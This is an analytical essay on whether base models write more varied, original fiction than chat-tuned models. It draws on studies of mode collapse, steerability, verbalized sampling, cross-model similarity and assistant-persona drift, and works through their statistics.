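When a writer selects heavily among a model's continuations, it is hard to judge how good the model is. *Language Ex Machina* is a long essay about language that Janus produced with the base model code-davinci-002. The first prompt was only a heading and the symbol that begins a quotation. Janus then chose continuations in Loom, made occasional small edits, and steered toward ideas that Janus already had in mind but had never seen in print. The essay is often striking, but most of its links are dead, and it attributes a famous line of Hegel's to the mathematician Georg Cantor.

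Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that a similar sample is a "rigged demo". The sample is a chapter of Harry Potter fan fiction whose characters seem to work out that a text generator is writing them. Janus spent a long time picking branches and then chose a favorite result, and the blog quoted the best parts of it. Samples selected this way show what a skilled person can get from a base model, but they are very little help in predicting what another user will get.

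Selection can also make the writer lazy. Reynolds and McDonell tested their early interface on five people, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Three reported feeling a creative freedom they hadn't imagined. But when text was easy to generate and hard to change, users began accepting whatever the model offered, as if playing a text adventure game. Flaws in the interface could also weaken their sense of ownership over the work. The researchers responded by making it easier to edit, move and merge passages.

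### The value of rare outputs

Gwern has argued for using base models to write fiction since the early days of GPT-3. *GPT-3*, Gwern's collection of poems, parodies and stories written with the original model, includes advice on prompting it. In *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, Gwern notes that the samples from June 2020 still read well, even though GPT-4 was far better than that model at programming. Gwern says the later models are dull because companies tuned them to be inoffensive and commercially useful.

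If so, a bad story from a chatbot is weak evidence about the underlying model. As Gwern puts it, "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". That is right, but it doesn't support Gwern's further inference that the underlying model must be much better than its chatbot version, because the chatbot's stories only set a lower bound on the underlying model's ability. Gwern's point about sampling could also be used to excuse any number of bad stories from a base model.

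A stronger version of the case depends on how the models are tested. According to *Ok AI Can Write Pretty Good Fiction Now*, Gwern has also argued that a fair test against good human writing would give the model plenty of context, generate many stories and keep the best. Human writers don't publish their first drafts either. In such a test, a model's rare successes matter more than its average. Suppose a base model's stories average 4 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a chat-tuned model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve.

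| Stories generated | Best from the base model, on average | Best from the chat-tuned model, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 7.1 |

With these made-up scores, the base model pulls ahead at seven stories. But someone has to read all seven and recognize the best one. And if the chat-tuned model's average were 9, the base model couldn't catch up in any realistic number of attempts. So the argument depends on the two models' average quality as well as their variety.

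Gwern also raises the possibility of an "overhang", in which base models might already be capable of good creative writing but almost nobody uses them for it. If someone released a strong, open base model with a better sampling method, professional writers could suddenly face the kind of competition illustrators face from image generators.

### Whitman in rhyme

One of Gwern's favorite examples is *Bits of Grass* (2023), a study of poetry from the first months of GPT-4. Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues asked text-davinci-003, gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for poems in the style of Walt Whitman, who wrote free verse. Most of the poems were in rhymed four-line stanzas. Telling the two newer models to drop the rhymes and the stanzas usually didn't help.

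GPT-4 reproduced five of ten Whitman poems almost exactly when the researchers asked for their text, so unfamiliarity with his work doesn't explain the rhymed pattern. They then filled GPT-4's prompt with 17 of his poems, each with a summary, and asked for a new poem to match a new summary. They estimated that only about 25% of the results avoided the rhymed pattern and superficially resembled his poetry. The results didn't improve when they removed the instruction and left only the examples, much as one would prompt a base model.

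The researchers also trained a classifier to tell Whitman's poems from the imitations. It classified all 200 test poems correctly for each of the three models when they were given no examples, and about 199 when GPT-4 was given the 17 samples. It almost always identified even the imitations that looked right. Poems from an older, smaller GPT-3 model, which the researchers had fine-tuned on Whitman in earlier work, were much harder to distinguish from his. The classifier was right about them only 61.5% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Nobody knows which features the classifier used, and some may have had little to do with style.

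The study didn't prompt a base model with the same 17 poems, so it can't show that one would have done better. Gwern blames both human ratings and tokens. Raters can easily hear whether a poem rhymes but find free verse harder to judge. The model processes text in chunks called tokens instead of letters or sounds, which makes rhyming difficult. The safest way to please raters is therefore to stick to familiar rhymes. Gwern lists the study among papers that mistake the effects of tuning for a limit of language models. This is a little unfair, since Sawicki and colleagues conclude only that fine-tuning worked better than prompting and that later models might change that result.

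These results are now out of date, and today's chat-tuned models can write free verse. Matching a particular person's writing is still harder, as Qwen 3 32B's imitations of 50 bloggers showed. Gwern's newer work also uses chat-tuned models. *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing* describes having a model extract a manual of style from Gwern's writing, but gives no measured comparison with a base model.

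### Numbers, games and poems

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) makes the comparison missing from the Whitman study. It tests the base version of Llama 3.1, at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, against four tuned versions of the same model. One is Meta's own chat version. The other three come from successive stages of Tulu 3, a public tuning recipe that applies supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

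The first test asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each model. West and Potts measured unevenness with the chi-squared statistic:

chi-squared = sum over numbers i of (times i appeared − times expected)² / times expected

The tuned models did worse, scoring roughly ten times as high as the base models or higher. All of them favored 7, as people do, and Meta's chat version answered 7 most of the time. The base models also chose 7 more than any other number, but only slightly, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing bias. Raising the temperature didn't fix this. Even when the tuned 8-billion-parameter models' next tokens were at least as unpredictable as the base model's, their numbers were less evenly distributed, because much of the extra randomness produced answers that weren't valid numbers.

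When West and Potts asked the models for ten numbers at once, the overall counts of each number became more even. Three of the four tuned versions of the larger model scored better than its base version (18.3 to 22.9, compared with 29.2; lower is better). But the tuned models achieved this by avoiding repeats. A sequence of ten random numbers from 0 to 10 most often contains three repeats, and so did the base models' sequences. The tuned models' sequences most often contained none, which happens by chance only about once in 650 sequences.

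The next two tests were games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that read the model's probabilities before each round and played whatever would beat its most likely move. Each model played 500 games of ten rounds. In hide-and-seek, the model chose a hiding place and the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The scores below are the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

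| Version of Llama 3.1 | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu, fine-tuning only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, complete | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat version | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

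The base models did best in every column, though they were far from random. Fine-tuning and DPO caused most of the decline in the Tulu models, and reinforcement learning added little to it. Karouzos and colleagues found a similar pattern for variety in OLMo 3.

This opponent can read a model's probabilities, so the model's chance of losing at rock-paper-scissors is roughly the probability of its most likely move. That probability was usually near 50% for the base models, while Meta's larger chat model sometimes became almost completely predictable. All the tuned models were more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss. Human opponents can't read a model's probabilities, so these scores exaggerate how much tuning would hurt a model's play in a real game. West and Potts add that becoming more predictable might be good for safety, since bluffing and deception also depend on being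 unpredictable.

In the last test, West and Potts had the larger base model, Meta's chat version and the complete Tulu version write four-line poems about coffee, sleep, weather and smartphones. Each model wrote five poems per topic. Crowd workers then compared pairs of poems, judging in separate rounds which was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. A statistical model turned their answers into rankings. The table shows which model wrote the top-ranked poem.

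| | Most original | Most pleasant | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta's chat version | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Tulu, complete | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If the three models were equally original, a given model would rank first for originality on all four topics about once in 81 tries. But readers' preferences were almost unrelated to originality (a rank correlation of −0.08, compared with 0.34 for pleasantness), and the base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15. A company that trains a model on preferences like these would get pleasant poems without deciding to discourage original ones.

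All five of the chat version's sample poems about sleep start with the word "Softly". Three of its coffee poems share one first line, and the other two share another. The base model's winning coffee poem is about brain chemistry and ends by telling the brain to wake up. Its winning sleep poem is weaker evidence of originality, because it uses "thy" to address sleep and sounds like an imitation of an old poem.

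This was a small contest. Each ranking rests on 60 comparisons, so an average poem appeared in only eight, and the raters were paid crowd workers, not poets or editors. The researchers also kept sampling until each model had produced 20 poems of the right length, so the results don't reflect the effort of discarding failures. Still, the four tuned versions all came from the same base model, which makes this better evidence about tuning than any writer's comparison of unrelated models. West and Potts cite a similar view from the human editors of *I Am Code*, a book of AI poetry, who found through use that newer, more heavily tuned models wrote worse poems.

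### Loops and lost plots

Writers who use base models have to put up with unpredictable output, as a discussion under *Ok AI Can Write Pretty Good Fiction Now* shows. One commenter prompted Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model, with "Write me a poem about a hamster driving a jeep". In one result, the model continued as if the prompt were an exam question and wrote the next question, about Charlotte Brontë's godmother. Another result was a free-verse poem that began with the hamster and ended with an unnamed "she" turning left, turning right and not going. The third was a simple rhyme about hamsters fetching food in their jeeps, which the commenter compared to a fourth grader's work. Another reader liked this rhyme much better than the polished story in the post.

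Repetition is the best-known fault of base models. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, GPT-3 writes "and" on one line after another, then writes that the essay discusses how to use GPT-2. The web pages in its training data included discussions of GPT-2 that quoted such loops, so a loop is evidence that the document is about language models. A writer using Loom would delete the branch after the second "and", but nobody is there to do that when a program runs unattended.

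Plots are harder to fix than single lines, because a line can read well and still lead nowhere. Reynolds and McDonell's users found it surprisingly easy to keep long stories consistent by choosing carefully among branches, although GPT-3 could read only a limited stretch of text at a time. But the users had to remember the plot themselves and notice when a branch contradicted it.

When a commenter complained that AI stories are average in every detail, the novelist who wrote the post replied that averageness is about 10% of the problem and the other 90% is that the details are arbitrary and badly chosen. More randomness would fix the first part and make the second worse. This is a good argument against unselected base-model text. It is weaker against Loom, where the writer chooses the details, but then much of the credit for a good story belongs to the writer.

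### Writers won over by chat-tuned models

The same novelist, who writes for pleasure, had written in *AI Can't Write Good Fiction* that "passable" was the limit of what AI could do. Three months later, in mid-2025, they changed their mind after trying Claude 4 Opus, a chat-tuned model from Anthropic. Without using a tree or samples, they asked for a story about a modern relationship that avoided clichés and heavy-handedness, then for a happier and much sparer version. The second story, in which a burned-out woman skips work and goes to a farmers' market with her partner, struck them as good enough for a decent literary magazine.

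Readers disagreed about the story. One called it "the usual slop". Another complained that the model had turned "modern" into white-collar jobs, jogging and burnout, and that all such models seem to write in the same voice. They also argued over a phrase about the couple buying vegetables they didn't need. The novelist thought it made no sense, but another reader found it touching because the couple were there to enjoy the morning, not to shop. The novelist also expected to tire of the model after 50 stories, and had already noticed how often it wrote minor characters who sing in courtyards.

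Good results from chat-tuned models can take work too. Kaj Sotala, whose stories written with Claude had helped change the novelist's mind, typically exchanges 10 to 20 messages with the model about the characters before it writes any prose. Sotala's rule of thumb is to ask how well a human writer would do with the same prompt. Building a document for a base model is a different skill, but in both cases the writer steers the model by supplying detail. Another commenter suspected that many people put a little creativity into a prompt, get a story with exactly that much creativity, and don't notice how many details they left to the model.

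Professionals are divided as well. A journalist writing in Torment Nexus' *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* thought the output of OpenAI's fiction-writing model was pretty good, and named the novelist Jeanette Winterson as another admirer. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* goes further, concluding from a set of very short stories about demons that AI can apparently outperform professional writers at that length. The format didn't help the human writers, one of whom saved the demon for a final twist that fell flat because the blogger knew the prompt and had just read seven other stories about demons. Because the comparison was between AI and people, it can't show whether a base model would have beaten a chat-tuned one.

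### Which base models a writer can get

The novelist suggested that a base model would do even better, but hadn't tried one, and Claude 4 Opus has no public base version. According to a comment under *The Compleat Cybornaut*, OpenAI shared the base version of GPT-4 only with a limited group of researchers studying alignment or the risks and impact of AI, so a novelist wouldn't have qualified.

Writers can instead use base models with published weights, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 in three sizes, the Allen Institute's OLMo 3, several of Alibaba's Qwen models and Mistral's small Ministral 3. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so writers usually use it through a hosting company. West and Potts ran the 70-billion-parameter version at reduced precision on four workstation graphics cards. The 8-billion-parameter version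 needs about 16 gigabytes and fits on one good graphics card, but West and Potts found models of that size noticeably worse at writing four-line poems to order.

Llama 3.1 was released in 2024, and even its largest version is far weaker on most tasks than the closed chat models of late 2026. Newer open base models are stronger for their size, but they may already write somewhat like the assistant these writers want to avoid. A writer today must therefore choose between a weaker model with more varied output and a stronger one with more uniform output, so a preference for the stronger model doesn't show that tuning improved its prose.

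Some tools offer Loom's branching tree without requiring a base model. *textile*, a version of Loom, can use Claude and Gemini as well as Llama and DeepSeek. The writer gets a stronger model and can still branch, choose and backtrack, but if the model strongly favors one ending, most of the branches will lead to it.

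## Chat-tuned models aimed away from their defaults

The usual argument for chat-tuned models is that users can tell them what to write, and this works well for common requests, such as making an email longer and more formal. Requests to make a text shorter and more formal are rarer. Benchmarks built from chat logs contain few of these requests, so a model can score well on them without handling such requests. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, by Trenton Chang and colleagues, gives common and unusual combinations of changes equal weight.

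### Two ways to miss

Chang and colleagues score every text on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each score runs from 0 to 1, a range that covers 95% of about 8,300 news articles, Reddit posts, book chapters and plot summaries. The four scores make each text a point in a four-dimensional space, and a user who asks for a rewrite is asking to move the text to another point. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the point the user wanted and the rewrite's point.

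They split this error into two parts. Miscalibration means making too much or too little of the requested change. Side effects, which they also call orthogonality, are movement in a direction the user didn't request:

miscalibration = error along the requested direction / distance the user requested

side effects = error at right angles to the requested direction / distance the text actually moved

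Suppose a user wants a text to be more formal but no harder to read.

| | Formality | Reading difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| What the user wants | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| What the model returns | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Formality rose by 0.3 instead of the intended 0.4, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Reading difficulty also rose by 0.3, and the text moved √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42 in total, so the side-effect score is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²) = 0.32. This rewrite would score fairly well on a test that measured only formality.

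In the main experiment, chat-tuned models rewrote 64 texts toward 32 goals each, and every goal required changing three of the four attributes. The median steering error was 0.45 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.43 for GPT-4.1, compared with 0.77 for picking scores at random. Larger models were better calibrated, with miscalibration of 0.67 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.46 for the 70B version. Side effects barely improved with size, and the best median was 0.72.

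That last number overstates the side effects, because when a user requests several changes, making them in the wrong proportions also counts as movement at right angles to the requested direction. If a user wants equal increases in formality and length, and the model raises only formality, by the right amount, the side-effect score is 0.71, even though the model changed nothing it shouldn't have.

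Requests involving only formality and reading difficulty give clearer evidence. When the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read, it tended to make them more formal too. Its steering error was 0.40 when they asked it to move difficulty and formality in the same direction and 0.54 when they asked for opposite directions, such as harder to read but less formal.

### More attempts and more training

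Better prompts brought the size of the change closer to what was requested. For Llama 3.1 8B, adding concrete suggestions (such as combining short sentences) and removing an instruction to change nothing else cut miscalibration from 0.67 to 0.44. Side effects stayed high with every prompt.

The researchers also had the model write several versions and kept the one with the lowest steering error, a method called best-of-N sampling. With four versions, the 8-billion-parameter Llama reached a median error of 0.40, slightly better than one attempt by GPT-4.1. The small model could evidently write better versions than it usually did. But doubling the number of versions lowered the error by at most 0.03 each time, so even 128 versions can't have brought it below about 0.25. The method also needs a way to score the versions, which is hard to provide for a goal like "sounds like my grandmother".

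Reinforcement learning worked better. Chang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with the steering error as a penalty. They steered only formality and reading difficulty, and requested one change at a time. The table shows averages on new texts.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
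| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

The untrained model had few side effects partly because it did so little. It returned 13% of the texts unchanged, which no longer happened after training.

The trained model also received requests for two changes. Chang and colleagues report that the gap in side effects between opposite-direction and same-direction requests shrank from 0.114 to 0.005, and they take this as a sign of more independent control. But the gap shrank mainly because side effects on the easier, same-direction requests rose from 0.216 to 0.322, while those on the opposite-direction requests hardly fell (0.330 to 0.317).

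Individual rewrites show what the model learned, and also a weakness in the measurements. Reading difficulty is a US school grade computed from a formula:

grade = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

In one example, the models were asked to make a Reddit post about a farewell party more formal and easier to read. The original post had a reading grade of 6.0. The untrained model introduced "the individual in question, who shall be referred to as X" and raised the grade to 13.2. The trained model also used longer words, but it cut the average sentence from 22.5 words to 12.5 and lowered the grade to 5.8. The researchers picked this example because it showed the largest improvement in side effects.

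In another case, the trained model made a news story informal by adding filler like "totally" and "you know". The filler lengthened the sentences, which raised the formula's reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. This counted as a side effect, though few readers would find the chatty version harder. When a language model judged which of two texts was harder to read, it agreed with the formula only 73% of the time. Some of the measured side effects therefore come from the formulas. The study also included no base models, so it can't show whether chat tuning caused the rest.

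### Reproducing the model's own output

A user may miss a target because the model can't produce it. Vafa and colleagues rule this out by sampling an output from a model, showing it to a person, and asking that person to get the same model to produce it again. Since the model has already produced the target, the producibility gap is zero, and any remaining difference between the target and the person's result is a failure of steering.

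The main study used ten image generators. In it, 277 people tried to reproduce 554 images, with five attempts at each, and other people judged the results. The judges were dissatisfied with 60% of the reproductions and very satisfied with only 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

The image model was also part of the problem. For 54% of first attempts, judges thought the prompt described the target better than it described the image the model had made from it. Users also seem to have learned little from seeing their results. The researchers had GPT-4o write variations on each user's first prompt without showing it the target or any of the images. The best of these variations achieved 52% of the person's improvement when GPT-4o had as many tries as the person, and 87% when it had 20.

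Users improved their images more by choosing between variations than by rewriting their prompts. In a second study with 500 people and an older image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, users wrote one prompt and then saw two variations of the current image in each round. They could pick one or keep what they had. Reinforcement learning on simulated users determined how different the variations should be. The last image was better than the first 74% of the time, compared with 55% when users rewrote their prompts, and the average improvement was more than twice as large. Loom users steer text in much the same way, by picking a branch.

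This evidence comes largely from image models. In the much smaller study of language models, 62 people tried to make five chat-tuned models turn a news headline into a target headline that the same model had written. They could see the target but couldn't use its words unless they were also in the original headline. Judges were very satisfied with about 18% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, no better than chance.

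One user was aiming for the headline "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". The first attempt asked for something like a skeptical scientific article and came fairly close. The user then kept adding instructions, including one to make the headline less scientific, and by the fifth attempt the "critical analysis" was gone. The task was harder than ordinary use because the study banned words the user could otherwise have typed, such as "critical analysis". The study didn't include a base model, so it's unclear whether one would have done better.

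### Asking for several answers with probabilities

A user who can't describe the target exactly can still pick it out if the model produces varied answers. Retraining can restore lost range or steerability, as Spectrum Tuning and recognition training did, but most users can't retrain a model. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose using a prompt instead.

They start from a theory of why chat-tuned models repeat themselves. People tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, so a rater may prefer the more typical of two equally good answers. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

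reward(y) = usefulness(y) + α × ln P0(y)

P0(y) is the base model's probability of answer y, which measures how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of raters' bias toward typical answers. A test of whether α is above zero used 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct. Answers with a higher probability under a base model tended to get better ratings for helpfulness. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another.

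Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal result of RLHF gives

P*(y) = P0(y)^(1 + αβ) × exp(β × usefulness(y)) / Z

where a higher β again means a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting model. For two equally useful jokes, the usefulness terms cancel and only the exponent matters. If α is 0.5 and β is 10, the exponent is 6, and starting odds of 4 to 1 become about 4,100 to 1. This is the same as sampling from the base model at a temperature of one sixth. On this account, a perfect reward model would still cause collapse, because it would faithfully reproduce the raters' taste for the familiar. (The estimates of α use average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so they support the direction of the effect better than its size.)

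The theory predicts that a tuned model will settle on the base model's most likely answer, which is hard to reconcile with text-davinci-002's tendency to answer 97 or with the many stories about Elias.

The timing of the loss of variety also makes typicality bias look like one contributor to collapse rather than its main cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems at each stage of Tulu 3 70B's training, as 100% minus the average similarity between poems. It was 45.4% for the base model, 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 10.8% after DPO, so about 70% of the loss came before any training on preferences. Fine-tuning doesn't have to narrow a model either. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), a model can end up less or more varied than its target, depending on the model and the data.

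Verbalized sampling can work even if the theory is incomplete. The prompt asks for several answers, usually five, each with its probability. A user who wants something unusual can ask only for answers with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for a joke, it tells one very common joke, but if asked for a distribution of jokes, it gives a spread of them. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for the distribution of US states, its stated probabilities closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of pretraining text.

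They also asked for stories beginning "Without a goodbye". When prompted directly, the model wrote three stories about a woman named Elara who had vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, its stories were about an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the last star going out, and a DJ collapsing behind his turntables.

People rated how different pairs of outputs were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

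| | One answer at a time | A list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

On the automatic measure, verbalized sampling made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did. For the Tulu model after DPO, it raised the variety of poems from 10.8% to about 30%, which is two thirds of the base model's level. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much variety as smaller ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged that the basic prompt lowered quality somewhat, and more so for smaller models. Versions that had the model reason first, or continue over several turns, improved the quality of the larger models' writing.

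For jokes, however, asking for a list gave nearly all of the gain without any probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found the same on simple questions with many correct answers. When asked for all the answers, GPT-4o covered 93% of them in its first 100 responses. Also asking for probabilities reduced this to 87%, and the original verbalized-sampling prompt reached 78%. Llama 8B covered 92%, 94% and 89% with the same three prompts. The probabilities seem to matter more for stories and poems, where a plain list helped much less.

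Several answers also have to share one reply, and Zhang and colleagues noticed that quality fell when they requested too many at once.

### Switching to another model

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that someone tired of one chatbot's ideas may not gain much by switching to another. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with GPT-4, repeating each request 50 times per model, and reported results for 25 of the models in detail. They compared the answers' embeddings using a similarity score that is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

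When a single model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used "Elevate your iPhone with our" when describing phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page.

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two answers would be anyway. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests have a similarity close to zero, but they describe this only as a reference for the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used a stricter comparison by pairing answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs also scored above 0.8. The original study's same-request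 pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains, but a score that high doesn't prove that two answers share an idea.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. A plot of the answers showed two main groups, which compared time to a river and to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request with 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5% of 750 answers and the weaver in 13.6%. In answers that Jiang and colleagues collected from 43 models, the shares were 90.2% and 3.3%. One idea therefore dominated rather than two, followed by many rare ones such as a glacier and a calligrapher. Time was among the least varied of the twelve topics tested.

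Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a prompt can bring out the rare ideas because they already appear, and they found that prompting raised measured variety. But many of the rare metaphors came from five models that tended to offer several per answer, which makes this less encouraging. Among answers that committed to a single metaphor, 85% used the river. Neither study asked people for metaphors, so nobody knows how many of 750 people would also have chosen a river.

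The cause of the similarity between models is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data, or training on text that other models wrote. Gwern's page on *mode collapse* similarly argues that so many developers have used ChatGPT to write and rate their training data that other models now reproduce its habits. It adds that the problem persists because tuning makes the default answer look better, while people can see the lost variety only by comparing many outputs.

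### How firmly the assistant persona holds

The Assistant Axis, the direction in a model's activations that Lu and colleagues also used to steer base models, gives researchers a way to look for the default persona inside a chat-tuned model. To find where the model is along this direction at a given moment, they can compute

position on the axis = sum over all activations i of activation(i) × axis(i)

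The value is high when the model's internal state resembles its usual state as an assistant, and it falls as that state moves toward some other character.

Lu and colleagues found that models often drift away from the assistant persona even when nobody asks them to play a character. This often happens in conversations that push a model to reflect on its own processes and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users. Keeping the activations within a fixed range along the axis made the model's behavior more stable. The researchers conclude that post-training moves a model to one region of the space of possible personas but ties it there only loosely.

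How firmly a model holds its persona is separate from how varied its output is. A model can drift far from the assistant persona, settle on a gloomy ghost, and then tell the same ghost story every time. Drift also differs from steering, because the user who triggers it usually didn't want it and may not notice.

### A chatbot imitating a base model

Some users try to make a chat-tuned model behave like a base model. *LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* describes an attempt with Claude Opus 4, in which the writer gave the model samples of their own writing and an outline, then had it predict the finished post. The result was much closer to the writer's style than an ordinary chatbot draft, but the writer still had to edit heavily, combine several outputs and write some parts from scratch.

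In the comments, Gwern asked whether this was really the base model or "the assistant persona pretending to be a base model". Gwern expects an imitation to fail to reproduce a base model's rare outputs, which are much of its value. The text would look rougher and less like a chatbot's, but the same few ideas would keep coming back. The same problem arose when the assistant imitated a bad-tempered reviewer. Gwern has since reported that current models, including Anthropic's Fable, still don't produce anything Gwern-like when asked to write like Gwern.

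The replies to Gwern's question contain no measurements, and reading a few samples wouldn't answer the question. If the base model would give a story a particular unusual ending 1% of the time and the imitation would do so 0.01% of the time, a few samples from each would probably not include that ending.

| Stories generated | Chance of seeing the ending, base model | Chance of seeing it, imitation |
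|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95% | 3% |

After ten stories, most readers would not have seen the ending from either model. An overall comparison of the two distributions could also miss the difference. The lost ending would add only 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.0001) = 0.046 to the KL divergence between them, and common outputs could easily contribute more.

Gwern suggested several checks, including random numbers, invented surnames, and whether the imitation's token probabilities match those of a real base model. The last is the most informative, provided the results are broken down by how rare the tokens are. A researcher could take human-written passages, find the tokens to which the base model gave a probability of about 1%, and look up the imitation's probabilities for the same tokens. If the imitation is faithful, these should also average about 1%. If Gwern is right, the two models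 will agree on common tokens, but the imitation's probabilities for rare ones will be much lower than the base model's.

The researcher can't tell from token probabilities whether a model's stories wander and then all end at a wedding party, so they would also need to generate several hundred continuations of each opening from both models and have readers count the distinct plots. The count should include only plots that make sense, because some of a base model's rare outputs are mistakes.

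The closest existing evidence supports Gwern's view. Shapira and colleagues found that base models still predicted people's moves better than chat-tuned models when both got plain text, but they didn't ask the chat-tuned models to imitate base models. Only Anthropic could run the full test on Claude Opus 4, but anyone with enough computing power could run it on Llama 3.1 or OLMo 3.
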